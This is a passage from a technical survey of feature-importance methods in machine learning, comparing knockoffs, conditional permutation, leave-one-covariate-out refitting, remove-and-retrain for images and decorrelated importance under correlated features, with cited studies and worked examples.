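Knockoffs must leave the joint distribution unchanged when swapped with the original features, which is a stricter requirement than drawing each feature from its conditional distribution. Suppose two normal features have a correlation of 0.9, and we draw a replacement for X₁ given X₂ and, separately, a replacement for X₂ given X₁. Each replacement fits its row, but their correlation with each other is only 0.9³, or about 0.73. Swapping both columns would therefore change the joint distribution, so these replacements are not knockoffs. This doesn't matter when scoring one feature at a time, because the two replacements never appear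 in the same row. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (Blesch, Koenen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the extra condition may be overly strict and a disadvantage for some tasks.

The definition is looser in another respect, because an exact copy of the data satisfies both conditions. Replacing a feature with its own copy changes no prediction, so every feature would score zero. The size of a knockoff score therefore depends on how much the knockoffs differ from the originals. Borgonovo and colleagues, who also generate knockoffs from normal scores, state that the resulting importance is twice the total Sobol index. That holds only if each knockoff is also independent of its original given the other features, which the definition does not require.

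For a test of whether a feature matters at all, the size of the score is less important. Watson and Wright replace the feature with its knockoff in held-out rows and record the change in loss Δᵢ for each row. They call the average change the *conditional predictive impact*, and divide it by its standard error for a one-sided paired t-test:

t = mean(Δ) / ( s / √n )

Here s is the standard deviation of the n changes. For small samples they use Fisher's exact test, which randomly swaps the labels "real" and "knockoff" within each row and checks how often the average change is at least as large as the observed average. Neither test requires another model of the outcome.

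### Learning the joint distribution

Generative models learn the distribution of a data set and can then produce new rows. Most are neural networks that need a lot of tuning and computation, but Blesch and colleagues use an *adversarial random forest*, which handles numeric and categorical features together.

1. Shuffle every column independently to make a fake data set with no dependence between features.
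2. Train a random forest to tell real rows from fake ones. Its splits pick up the dependence that the shuffling destroyed.
3. Make better fakes by drawing each feature's value separately within the forest's leaves, and train a new forest on real rows and new fakes. Repeat until the forest does no better than guessing. The features are then roughly independent within each leaf.
4. Estimate the distribution of each feature separately in each leaf.

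To replace Xⱼ in a row, the method randomly draws a leaf, with more weight on leaves that match the row's other features, and then draws a value of Xⱼ from that leaf. If the forest has separated men from women, every man in the earlier example gets "no" for pregnancy, because the leaves that match him contain no other value.

Blesch and colleagues compared this sampler with knockoffs on two normally distributed features and two features with ten categories each. Only one feature of each type affected the outcome directly. Gaussian knockoffs, applied to categories recoded as columns of zeros and ones, detected the important categorical feature only in very large samples. Knockoffs designed for mixed data did about as well as the adversarial forest. Drawing 20 replacements per row instead of one made the tests more powerful and more stable, especially in small samples. With 20 draws, the forest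 was also much faster than the mixed-data knockoffs.

A single fitted forest can condition on any subset of the features, whereas knockoffs require a new fit for each subset. Blesch and colleagues used this flexibility to analyze a year of hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature became much less important for predicting rentals once they conditioned on season, and even less important once they also conditioned on the hour of the day.

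One of their results is harder to explain. When they conditioned only on whether a day was a workday, the importance of the hour *rose*, which they attribute to people riding at different times on holidays. But workdays and holidays have the same 24 hours, so the type of day gives almost no information about the hour. Sampling the hour conditionally should therefore be nearly the same as shuffling it, and should produce nearly the same importance score. The rise may be an artefact of the estimated distribution.

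### Too coarse or too fine

Like the grid of Strobl and colleagues, the newer samplers can be too coarse or too fine. In an adversarial forest, this depends on the minimum leaf size, which Blesch and colleagues varied from 2 to 100 in samples of 1,000 rows. With large leaves, the sampler misses some of the dependence between features, and useless features tested as important slightly too often. With very small leaves, the new values barely differ from the old ones, and the test missed more real effects. A minimum of 20 worked well in their simulations, but it may not suit other data. They present the setting as a way to move between marginal and conditional importance. This is convenient for an analyst who wants something in between, but it also means that what the score measures depends partly on the default leaf size.

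Regressions have the same problem, but less visibly. A regression flexible enough to pass through every data point leaves residuals of zero, so shuffling them changes nothing and every feature gets a score of zero. Wies, Miltenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations*, ran into this problem with data on about 60,000 kidney transplants. A donor-quality index had the second-highest importance for predicting survival, but allocation rules give better kidneys to patients with a better prognosis, so the index is correlated with the recipient's age. To separate the two, they replaced the index with its residuals and trained a new forest. They warn that an overfitted regression makes the residuals, and hence the importance, artificially small. A regression that is too simple leaves some of the correlation in the residuals, which makes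 the share of the importance that comes from the other features look too small.

Chamma and colleagues suggest training the regression forest on the same test rows whose residuals they then shuffle. This risks overfitting, but their supplementary analyses indicate that tuning tree depth was enough to give well-calibrated p-values.

Different samplers can also give different importance scores for the same model. In another simulation, Blesch and colleagues generated five dependent features, of which only X₃ and X₄ directly affected the outcome. The adversarial forest's relative scores were close to the true ones. The knockoff method gave X₃ a score of zero, and a method that shuffles within subgroups did not properly correct the marginal scores.

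No method can avoid making assumptions about how the data are distributed. Watson and Wright cite a proof by Shah and Peters that no test of conditional independence is valid for every distribution, and one by Bates and colleagues that no algorithm can efficiently generate useful knockoffs for every distribution. Watson and Wright acknowledge that their own test can fail to control its errors when the knockoffs are poor.

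Watson and Wright's largest application shows how hard it is to check whether knockoffs preserve the correlations between features. They had measurements of 13,064 genes in only 94 breast tumours, and the knockoffs had to reproduce the dependence among some 85 million pairs of genes. A random forest predicted whether a tumour belonged to an aggressive subtype, and their test found 660 of 2,609 groups of genes significant. Two standard methods that test marginal associations found 137 and 74. A conditional test should usually find fewer than a marginal one, because other genes can account for part of each association. They treat the larger number as a success, and many of the top groups do come from cancer research. But knockoffs that failed to preserve the correlations could also produce extra discoveries, and nobody knows which of the 660 are real.

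### How often useless features look important

Simulations can measure the type I error rate, the share of useless features that a test wrongly identifies as important. The usual target is 5%. Chamma and colleagues explain why ordinary shuffling exceeds this rate when features are correlated. A fitted model may give a useless feature some weight as a stand-in for a correlated one, as the forest in the earlier example did with the feature that scored 0.45. A larger test set does not reduce the resulting score and only strengthens the evidence that it is above zero. Exact conditional replacement would reduce the score to zero.

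They trained neural networks on 300 rows with 100 normally distributed features in ten blocks, and raised the correlation within each block from 0 to 0.8. With ordinary shuffling, the error rate rose above the 5% target as the correlation increased. With residual shuffling, it stayed at the target. It also stayed there in five further settings at a correlation of 0.8, with different kinds of outcome and between 100 and 1,000 rows. Both methods ranked the important features above the useless ones about equally well, so the benefit of conditional replacement in these experiments was in choosing the cutoff between them.

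Watson and Wright simulated 10,000 data sets of 1,000 rows and ten features each, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring features. They tested linear regressions, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. The tests' error rate stayed at about 5% for all four, and the tests detected strong effects reliably except when a linear regression had to fit a curved relationship. For numerical outcomes, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in about 95% of runs. The t-test's intervals were much worse when the loss was the misclassification rate. With correlated features and a linear relationship, they contained the true value in only 74% of runs for logistic regression and 86% for random forests, while the intervals from Fisher's test contained it in close to 95%.

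Most of this evidence comes from normally distributed features, for which residual shuffling and Gaussian knockoffs are exactly right. The evidence from real data is less conclusive. Chamma and colleagues used brain scans and social variables to predict age and other characteristics of 8,357 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database. For age, ordinary shuffling marked 66 brain measurements as important, and the conditional method rejected 16 of them. They attribute the difference to ordinary shuffling wrongly selecting correlated brain measurements. But when they used the real features with a simulated outcome, so that they knew which features mattered, ordinary shuffling also kept its error rate at the target. Most of the correlations in those data are low, so some of the 16 rejected measurements may matter.

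### Two ways to recognise a useless feature

Conditional scores do well in such tests even with imperfect samplers, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues offer an explanation they call *double robustness*. The score of a useless feature tends to zero if either the sampler or the model is accurate. The model's errors do not matter when the sampler is accurate, as the covariance formula shows, and a model that has learned to ignore the feature makes the same prediction whatever the replacement values are. Refitting lacks this protection because it subtracts the errors of two separately trained models, and these errors need not cancel.

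When the model and the regression that predicts the feature are both only roughly right, their errors multiply. In a linear model with normal features and n training rows, the squared error in the useless feature's coefficient and the squared error of that regression both shrink in proportion to 1/n. The bias of the conditional score is their product, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/n², while the bias of refitting shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Ten times as much data therefore reduces the conditional score's bias to a hundredth and the bias of refitting to a tenth.

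Double robustness applies only to useless features. To measure *how* important a useful feature is, both the model and the sampler have to be accurate. Double robustness also partly protects ordinary shuffling, which can be seen as conditional replacement with a very bad sampler. In one of their simulations, with 50 features and a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours, ordinary shuffling correctly gave the useless features no importance because the model had learned not to use them.

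To estimate the total Sobol index itself, Reyero Lobo and colleagues draw k replacement values for each row, average the k *predictions*, and then compute the loss. The result, which they call Sobol-CPI, tends to (1 + 1/k) times the index, so they divide by that factor. With k = 1, the corrected estimate is ordinary conditional importance divided by two. With k = 100, the correction is 1%. A small k makes it easier to identify useless features, while a large k gives more precise estimates for important ones.

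They present the factor as a correction to a theorem by Hooker and colleagues that conditional importance and refitting importance are equal. The disagreement may be only about conventions, because the two measures are equal if one averages the predictions first, as Hooker and colleagues do in their population definition.

They also prove a limit on how much a bad sampler can raise the error rate of their significance test. For a target error rate α, the actual rate is at most α plus the *total variation distance* between the estimated and true conditional distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. This distance is computed over all the test rows together, so small errors can add up. If the sampler produces an impossible value in one row out of 1,000, the distance over 1,000 rows is at least 0.63, which makes the limit too high to be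 useful. The actual error rate may still be low if the model ignores the feature. Reyero Lobo and colleagues added an artificial feature to real breast cancer data, a noisy function of the other features that gave the model no new information. Their method gave it no importance at any level of correlation they tried, and the test still found some of the real features significant.

### What the extra model costs

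Residual shuffling needs a separate regression for every feature, so computation grows with the square of the number of features. Chamma and colleagues found it only slightly slower than ordinary shuffling and much faster than refitting, because they trained the neural network once and used fast random forests for the regressions. An adversarial forest needs only one fit for all features. Knockoffs can take far longer. Watson and Wright needed about 49 hours for the 13,064 genes.

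Sampling replacement values takes less computation than refitting only if the features are easier to model than the outcome. Reyero Lobo and colleagues think this is reasonable when all the features come from one process, such as a single measuring device. They add that data without outcomes are often plentiful, and the sampler can learn from those too. The argument is weaker for a hospital record that combines age, diagnosis codes and laboratory results. Du and colleagues place conditional permutation alongside refitting in the class of methods that require the most computation. Reyero Lobo and colleagues find that the two have the same computational complexity in the linear setting with normally distributed features.

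## Refitting the model without the feature

Conditional replacement keeps the trained model and changes the rows it is run on, whereas refitting trains a new model without the feature. The feature's importance is the resulting loss in accuracy. If the other features can make up for its absence, it is unimportant by this measure, however heavily the original model used it.

### Three ways to relearn

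The most direct method is leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO ("covariate" is another word for feature). Delete column j, run the same training procedure on what is left, and call the new model f₋ⱼ. Then compare the two models on rows that neither was trained on:

LOCO importance of feature j = (1/N) Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f₋ⱼ(xᵢ,₋ⱼ)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

Four patients are too few to set any aside for testing, but they are enough to illustrate the calculation. Without the pregnancy column, the best model predicts six visits for each woman, the average of ten and two. It is off by 4 for both women and correct for the men, so the average squared loss rises from 0 to 8. The pregnancy column now scores 8 for both tree A and tree B, compared with about 26.1 and 16 under shuffling, because no pregnant man enters the calculation.

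Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016) introduced LOCO in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*. They train both models on one half of the data and, for each row of the other half, compute how much larger the absolute error is without the feature. They then use a standard test to check whether the mean or median of these differences is above zero. In one example they had 200 rows and 500 features, of which five mattered. A lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, kept those five and 12 useless ones. The confidence intervals for the five were well above zero, and those for the other 12 were around zero. All the features were independent, so the example doesn't show how LOCO performs when features are correlated.

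Held-out data is essential. A commenter on *Can statistical software do better at giving warnings*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, pointed out that if a method overfits, removing even a spurious variable can increase the error.

Deleting a column also changes the number of columns available to the learning method. Mentch and Hooker (2014), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Random Forests via Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests*, therefore recommended replacing the feature with a randomized version in the training data and fitting a new forest. When the replacement is a shuffled copy, the method is called *permute-and-relearn*. Shuffling can still create unrealistic rows, such as pregnant men, but these rows are now in the training data with outcomes attached, so the new model learns what to predict for them instead of extrapolating. *Condition-and-relearn* also refits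 the model, but draws the replacement values to fit the rest of each row.

| Measure | Training data for the new model | Extra models |
|---|---|---|
| LOCO | Column j deleted | One, for the outcome |
| Permute-and-relearn | Column j shuffled | One, for the outcome |
| Condition-and-relearn | Column j redrawn given the other features | Two, for the feature and the outcome |

Each measure is the new model's loss minus the original model's, so a useful feature scores above zero. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou print the two terms in the opposite order in their 2021 article, which reverses the sign.

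### One target under squared loss

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou prove that, under squared loss, all three measures estimate the same quantity as conditional importance. Their proof uses the fact that the best prediction under this loss is an average outcome, and m(x) is the average among cases with features x.

1. Without column j, the best prediction is E[Y | X₋ⱼ], the average outcome given the other features.
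2. A shuffled column is unrelated to the outcome and to the other features. It adds nothing, so the best prediction is still E[Y | X₋ⱼ].
3. A conditionally drawn column is related to the other features but carries no further information about the outcome. The best prediction is again E[Y | X₋ⱼ].
4. Conditional importance keeps m and averages its predictions over the replacement values, which gives E[m(X) | X₋ⱼ]. An average of group averages, weighted by group size, is the overall average, so this too equals E[Y | X₋ⱼ].

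All four measures therefore compare m(X) with the same reduced prediction. The increase in loss is the total Sobol index, without the factor of two introduced by single random replacements.

The first three steps work for any loss, because a retrained model can always make the best prediction from the information it has. The fourth step fails for some losses. Suppose the loss is the misclassification rate and there is only one feature, which is "yes" in 60% of cases. The outcome is positive in 60% of the "yes" cases and in none of the others, so it is positive in 36% of cases overall. The best classifier predicts "positive" for every "yes" and is wrong in 24% of all cases.

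| Procedure | Error rate | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the feature: always predict "negative" | 36% | 0.12 |
| Keep the classifier, draw one replacement per case | 52.8% | 0.288 |
| Keep the classifier, take a majority vote over many replacements | 64% | 0.40 |

The vote does worst because most replacements are "yes", so every case gets a positive prediction. Retraining fits the model to the outcomes again, and most of those are negative. Absolute error has a similar problem because it is minimized by predicting the median, and the average of several groups' medians is not generally the median of the combined groups.

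### Testing whether a feature adds anything

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, make the refitting target the definition of importance, whatever the measure of accuracy. Let V(f) be the accuracy of f in the population, such as the share of variance it explains or the share of cases it classifies correctly. Then

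importance of feature j = V(best f using all features) − V(best f that ignores feature j)

This number cannot be negative, and it describes the population, not any particular model. Analysts can estimate it with whichever learning method predicts best. The same definition also applies to groups of features.

To estimate it, Williamson and colleagues put two trained models into the formula. This works well because the best f maximizes V. The slope there is zero, so a small error in f reduces V only in proportion to the square of that error. If the error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) as the sample size n grows, its effect on V shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the usual size of sampling error, and ordinary confidence intervals are valid. For flexible models they recommend *cross-fitting*, which means dividing the data into several parts, training on all but one, measuring accuracy on the part left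 out, and averaging over the parts. In their simulations, random forests without cross-fitting produced intervals that missed the true value too often.

These intervals fail when the true importance is exactly zero, which is the case that matters most for a test. Both models then approach the same function, so their losses on each row become nearly equal. The average difference and its standard error both shrink towards zero, and their ratio need not follow a normal distribution. Depending on the learning method, a test may reject far too often or almost never.

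Their remedy is to estimate accuracy with the feature from one part of the data and accuracy without it from another. The sampling errors of the two estimates no longer cancel, so the standard error stays meaningful. In simulations with two useless features, the cross-fitted version of this test kept its error rate at 5%.

Evaluating the two models on separate rows can lose much of the test's power, though. Suppose the noise in the outcome is normal with variance 1, each model is the best possible for its features, and leaving out the feature adds 0.02 to the squared loss. If both models predict the same 2,000 rows, the estimated increase in loss is about 3 standard errors above zero. If each predicts a separate 1,000 rows, the estimate is only about 0.3 standard errors above zero, and the test will almost always miss the effect.

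Williamson and colleagues applied the test to 611 laboratory-made HIV viruses to find which parts of the viral protein predict resistance to an antibody. They measured how much each of 13 groups of features improved prediction when added to geographic region alone, rather than to all the other groups. Overlapping groups could therefore all score highly. The sites where the virus attaches to human cells were among the most important groups, as laboratory experiments had suggested.

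### Useless columns that improve the model

A test of the best possible predictions depends on how well the fitted models approximate them. In *Getting Better from Worse*, Mentch and Zhou (2020) showed that adding columns of random numbers to a data set can make a model more accurate. They used bagging, which is a random forest that considers every feature at every split, on data with 100 rows and five real features, and added up to 250 columns of independent noise. When the real features contributed only 1% as much variance to the outcome as random error did, accuracy kept improving as they added columns, and with about 25 it overtook the best ordinary random forest. At 14%, accuracy stopped improving at about 50 columns and then fell. Noise columns correlated with the real features helped even when the signal was stronger.

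Mentch and Zhou explain this as shrinkage. With more noise columns, trees split on real features less often, so the average prediction responds less to each real feature. In an average of linear models with uncorrelated features, a feature chosen in a quarter of the models gets a quarter of its estimated coefficient. Shrinkage can reduce error when the estimates are poor. If a coefficient is 1 and its estimate has a standard error of 1, the estimate's expected squared error is 1. Halving the estimate lowers this to 0.5, with 0.25 from bias and 0.25 from variance.

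What this does to LOCO follows from a formula in *Measuring Variable Importance in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Confidence* (2024). The paper derives it for models of treatment effects, but the same algebra applies to ordinary predictions under squared loss:

expected LOCO score = total Sobol index + error of the reduced model − error of the full model

Here a model's error is its mean squared distance from the best possible prediction using its own features. A column of pure noise has an index of zero, so its score is positive whenever including it makes the model more accurate. A useful feature can also have a negative score. If its index is 0.02 and the model's error is 0.05 without the feature and 0.09 with it, the expected score is 0.02 + 0.05 − 0.09 = −0.02.

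Mentch and Zhou applied Williamson and colleagues' test to bagged trees, with 500 training rows and a 5% significance level. When they dropped many independent noise columns from a data set with a weak signal, the test found those columns important nearly 30% of the time. In their view, the test correctly detects that the columns improve the model, but it is a mistake to conclude that the columns carry information about the outcome. They suggest reserving "essential" for features that improve a model more than randomized substitutes would.

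That defence works for Lei and colleagues, whose hypothesis concerns two particular trained models. It is less convincing for Williamson and colleagues, whose hypothesis concerns the best possible predictions. That hypothesis was true in these simulations, so 30% is a real error rate. Their theory does not guarantee 5% here, because it requires models that come close enough to the best possible predictions, and bagged trees with a weak signal evidently did not.

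### Replacing noise with the same kind of noise

In Mentch and Zhou's simulations, replacing noise columns with new noise, instead of dropping them, kept the rejection rate near 5%, provided the new columns had the same distribution as the old ones. A shuffled column doesn't meet that condition if the original was correlated with other features. When the noise columns had a correlation of 0.7 with a real feature and Mentch and Zhou replaced them with independent noise, the test rejected very often except at the weakest signals. It rejected more often as they replaced more columns.

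Hooker, Mentch and Zhou followed up on this warning in the 2021 article. They added noise features correlated at 0.7 with real ones and ran a test at the 5% level 100 times in each setting. Permute-and-relearn rejected the null hypothesis far too often. Relearning with draws from the true conditional distribution, or with knockoffs, kept the rejection rate near 5%. These estimates are rough, since a true rate of 5% will usually give an observed rate between 1% and 9% in 100 trials, but chance cannot explain the large excess for permute-and-relearn.

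The likely reason is that a noise column correlated with X₁ is a noisy copy of X₁. A tree that splits on it still picks up part of the effect of X₁, whereas a tree that splits on a shuffled column picks up nothing. Shuffling therefore makes the refitted model less accurate, so the original column looks valuable even though it adds no information beyond X₁. Permute-and-relearn thus avoids extrapolation but still assigns importance to features that are merely correlated with useful ones.

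Condition-and-relearn gives the new model the same number of columns with the same correlations. It removes only the information about the outcome that the other features don't provide, and any side effects of the column on training occur in both models and cancel. For this reason, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou regard it as essentially the gold standard. It is also the most demanding of the three methods, and its good results with exact conditional draws come from a simulation where the conditional distribution was known. A poor sampler would break some of the correlations and bring back part of the problem with shuffling.

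They also compared the measures on a bike-sharing data set with 14 features. Permutation importance ranked temperature and year in the opposite order from the measures that use another model. One would expect the choice of measure to affect these two features, because the season and month can be used to predict much of the temperature, while the other columns are little help in predicting the year. As with the peptides, nobody knows the correct ranking.

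### What refitting costs

LOCO requires a new model for every feature. The documentation of *xplainfi* recommends several refits per feature when training involves randomness, as it does for forests and neural networks. With 100 features, five-fold cross-fitting and five repeats, an analyst has to train 2,525 models. Testing features in groups reduces the number of models, but gives each group only one score.

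A recent family of methods avoids most of this work. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) describes LOCO-MP, by Gan and colleagues, which trains many models on small random subsets of the rows and columns, called minipatches. It predicts each row using only models trained without that row. To predict without feature j, it averages the models that also excluded that feature. It therefore needs neither refitting nor a held-out half of the data. However, as *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) explains, the score measures importance for the trained minipatch ensemble, so the method saves work only for someone willing to use that ensemble as the model. It does not reduce the work of refitting a neural network already in use.

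Refitting also measures something other than how the current model uses a feature, and more computing power cannot fix that. Like conditional permutation, LOCO gives a score of zero to any feature that another column duplicates, even if the model uses nothing else. Variants such as decorrelated LOCO try to correct this. A score of zero is right for a bank deciding whether it can stop collecting a piece of information, but wrong for a customer asking what the bank's current model did with that information.

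Refitting scores also differ in what they describe. Lei and colleagues describe two models trained on one half of the data. Fisher and colleagues' "algorithm reliance" is a property of the learning method. Williamson and colleagues want to measure a property of the population. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that, for squared loss, LOCO reaches this property if both fitted models converge to the best possible predictions. With a limited sample or a poorly chosen learning method, a low score may mean only that the method failed to extract the feature's predictive information.

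### Remove and retrain for images

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used refitting to evaluate attribution maps, which score each pixel by its importance to an image classifier's decision. (Sara Hooker is not Giles Hooker, the critic of permutation.) The usual check was to blank out the highest-scoring pixels and see how far accuracy fell. But a network trained on intact photographs may fail on blanked ones whether or not the missing pixels mattered. Their method, remove and retrain (ROAR), replaces those pixels with an average colour in both the training and the test images and trains a new network from scratch.

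Sara Hooker and colleagues trained a network that correctly classified 76.68% of intact images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, while networks retrained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from unfamiliar inputs, not lost information. Many popular attribution methods did no better than a random choice of pixels when judged by ROAR. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained network is not the one whose decisions the attribution map was meant to explain, and that redundant pixels can hide one another's importance.

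Later work found a problem with ROAR that LOCO does not have. LOCO deletes the same column from every row, but ROAR deletes different pixels from each image, so the pattern of deletions can itself be informative. If a map highlights the bird in a photograph, the blank area is shaped like a bird. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that such leaks strongly affected the results. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), a retrained network learns to predict the class from the mask, so researchers cannot measure how much information the removal destroyed. Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD, fills the gaps with noisy interpolation to disguise their shape. It skips retraining and reduces computation by up to 99%.

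Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another weakness in both methods. Blurring an attribution map cannot add information about the network, yet two ways of blurring improved the ROAR score in 74 and 76 of 81 comparisons, and the ROAD score in 76 and 78. They attribute this to the shape of the deleted area. Networks retrained on bird photographs with 90% of the pixels deleted were right 62% of the time when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but only 5% of the time when they formed a single randomly placed block. When deletions are scattered, a retrained network can recover much of the missing information from correlated neighbouring pixels, which a block deletion also removes.

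## Who gets credit for information that features share

Correlated features can substitute for one another. Conditional and refitting measures score a feature only by what it adds to the others, so two correlated features that each predict the outcome well can both score close to zero.

Suppose a correct model is f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃, where every feature has variance 1, X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.9, and X₃ is independent of both. The conditional scores are 0.38 for X₁, 0.38 for X₂ and 0.5 for X₃. X₃ ranks highest, although X₁ and X₂ together account for 94% of the variance in the predictions.

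Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, call this effect *correlation distortion*. They accept that scoring a feature near zero is technically correct when another feature can replace it, but they expect users to wrongly conclude that the outcome does not depend on it. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* treats this underestimation as no less serious than extrapolation. According to the same paper, Hooker and colleagues had noticed the problem, called it a "compensation effect", and suggested a correction mainly for linear regression.

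### Two identical columns

Credit is easy to calculate when two features are exact duplicates. Let the outcome Y equal X₁, which has variance 1, and let X₂ be a copy of X₁. Every model of the form f(x) = wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂ then predicts perfectly. Shuffling x₁ changes a prediction by w(x₁′ − x₁), and (x₁′ − x₁)² averages 2, so the marginal score of X₁ is 2w². The score of X₂ is 2(1 − w)². Conditional replacement gives both features a score of zero because each determines the other. Refitting without one of them also gives zero because the new model uses the remaining copy.

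| Model | Shuffle x₁ | Shuffle x₂ | Shuffle both together | Conditional or refitting score of either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ | 1.125 | 0.125 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

An even split gives each copy a score of 0.5, a quarter of what a single column would get. With k copies and equal weights, each scores 2/k², so ten copies score 0.02 each and only 0.2 in total. The data do not determine w, so ordinary least squares has infinitely many solutions here. A penalty on squared coefficients favours the even split.

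The table helps reconcile three apparently conflicting reports about marginal scores. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) finds that correlation leaves the scores unchanged, as Hooker and Mentch found for linear models. This is true within any one row of the table. Other researchers report that correlation dilutes the scores, and still others that it inflates them. Both of these effects come from training, which determines which row applies.

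Dilution and inflation can occur in the same model. In the forest described earlier, where half the trees relied on X₁ and half on a stand-in, the scores were 0.55 for X₁ and 0.45 for the stand-in. The correct marginal scores are 2 and 0, so training diluted X₁'s score and inflated the stand-in's.

Other causes can raise both scores. An unstable regression may produce a fit such as 2x₁ − x₂, which gives x₁ a score of 8 and x₂ a score of 2. Software that scores each tree separately, such as *randomForest*, can also raise both.

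### LOCO in an imaginary population

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, proposed to remove the effect of correlation from LOCO, the refitting score. They ask what the score would be if the feature were independent of all the others and still had the same relationship to the outcome. As before, m(x) is the best possible prediction. In the imaginary population, the best prediction without Xⱼ is

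m₀(x₋ⱼ) = E[ m(Xⱼ′, x₋ⱼ) ]

where Xⱼ′ comes from the feature's overall distribution. The *decorrelated LOCO* score is

E[ ( m(Xⱼ′, X₋ⱼ) − m₀(X₋ⱼ) )² ]

with Xⱼ′ independent of X₋ⱼ. For a linear relationship this is the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, which is half the marginal permutation score.

Borgonovo and colleagues state that the marginal score of a perfect predictor is always twice decorrelated LOCO under squared loss. This is true when the feature's effect does not depend on the other features, but it can fail when features interact. Suppose m(x) = x₁x₂ and the two features are standard normal with correlation r. Decorrelated LOCO gives X₁ a score of 1 for every r. The marginal score, found by shuffling x₁, is 2 + 2r², or 3.62 at r = 0.9. The scores differ in this way because shuffling compares each invented row with a real one, in which x₁ and x₂ tend to be large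 together. Decorrelated LOCO uses only independent draws.

Apart from interactions, then, Verdinelli and Wasserman want the quantity that ordinary shuffling aims at. Yet they share Hooker and colleagues' concern about regions with little data, and their own measure runs into it. To compute m₀ for a row, an analyst has to average predictions over values of Xⱼ that may never occur with the rest of that row. Their most general estimator corrects for errors in m by weighting each real row by

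p(xⱼ) p(x₋ⱼ) / p(x)

which is how much more common the row would be if the feature were independent. In the nearly empty corner of Hooker and colleagues' ten-feature simulation, the average weight is about 10,000.

They therefore also tried versions with stronger assumptions. One assumes that m is a separate effect of Xⱼ plus any function of the other features, and another adds products of Xⱼ with each of the others. A third drops every feature whose correlation with Xⱼ exceeds 0.5 and then computes ordinary LOCO. Debeer and Strobl use their threshold the opposite way, to select the strongly associated features to condition on.

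In one set of simulations, Verdinelli and Wasserman generated 100 datasets of 10,000 rows each and counted how often each method's confidence interval contained the decorrelated score. In the two designs below, one of the other features, Z, is a noisy copy of X, and the methods use random forests for their regressions.

| Method | Y = 2X³ + noise | Y = 2X² + XZ + noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LOCO | 0% | 0% |
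| Decorrelated LOCO, no assumed form | 75% | 5% |
| LOCO after dropping correlated features | 100% | 0% |
| Separate effect of X | 99% | 0% |
| Separate effect plus interactions | 30% | 100% |

No method worked in every case. The version with interactions did best overall, but it failed for the first outcome with forests and for the second with linear regressions. An analyst who doesn't already know the shape of the relationship would have trouble choosing among these methods.

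When Y is X₁ plus noise and X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, the decorrelated score of X₁ is 1 but its confidence interval is infinitely wide. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider both results appropriate, because it is impossible to tell from data which copy matters. Dropping correlated features before scoring gives each copy a score of 1, but it also credits features that have no effect of their own. Such a feature would score 0.81 if its correlation with X₁ were 0.9.

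By 2023 the same two statisticians were calling the removal of correlation a "Faustian bargain", because it introduces other kinds of bias. They recommended a simpler correction, which divides LOCO by the variance that remains in the feature after the others have predicted what they can:

normalised LOCO = LOCO / E[ ( Xⱼ − E[Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ] )² ]

In the earlier example with Y = X₁ + X₂ and a correlation of 0.9, this is 0.19/0.19 = 1, the squared coefficient. The calculation uses only real rows, but it assumes a linear relationship and can overcorrect when the relationship is nonlinear. If Y = X₁² and X₁ is standard normal, the score is 2 when X₂ is independent of X₁ and 3.28 when their correlation is 0.8.

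Normalising also magnifies errors. At a correlation of 0.99 the denominator is 0.02, so an error of 0.01 in LOCO becomes an error of 0.5 in the final score. For exact duplicates the formula gives 0/0, so the score is undefined.

### Passing credit back from independent features

Wasserman later helped develop a method that divides credit among correlated features instead of trying to isolate each one. The method, described in *Disentangled Feature Importance* by Du and colleagues, has three steps.

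1. Map the features to an equal number of independent ones, called Z₁, Z₂ and so on, while moving the data points as little as possible. Mathematicians call this optimal transport. Du and colleagues blur the mapping slightly, which makes it unique and allows categorical features.
2. Compute the total Sobol index of each Zₖ. Because the new features are independent, marginal and conditional replacement are the same thing.
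3. Pass each index back to the original features according to how strongly they vary with Zₖ.

If h(Z) is the best prediction from the new features, the formula is

credit to Xⱼ = Σₖ E[ Var( h(Z) | Z₋ₖ ) · (∂Xⱼ/∂Zₖ)² ]

The method estimates h by averaging the model's predictions on real rows, with weights, so the original model never has to predict for an invented row. The method still has to estimate the mapping, which Du and colleagues acknowledge can be difficult when there are many features and few rows. Their theory covers squared loss, and their confidence intervals require smooth mappings and reasonably accurate estimates of both the mapping and the regression.

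Their first simulation has ten normal features and the outcome Y = 5X₁ + noise. X₂ has no effect, but its correlation with X₁ is 0.8. The mapping then gives

X₁ = 0.894Z₁ + 0.447Z₂

X₂ = 0.447Z₁ + 0.894Z₂

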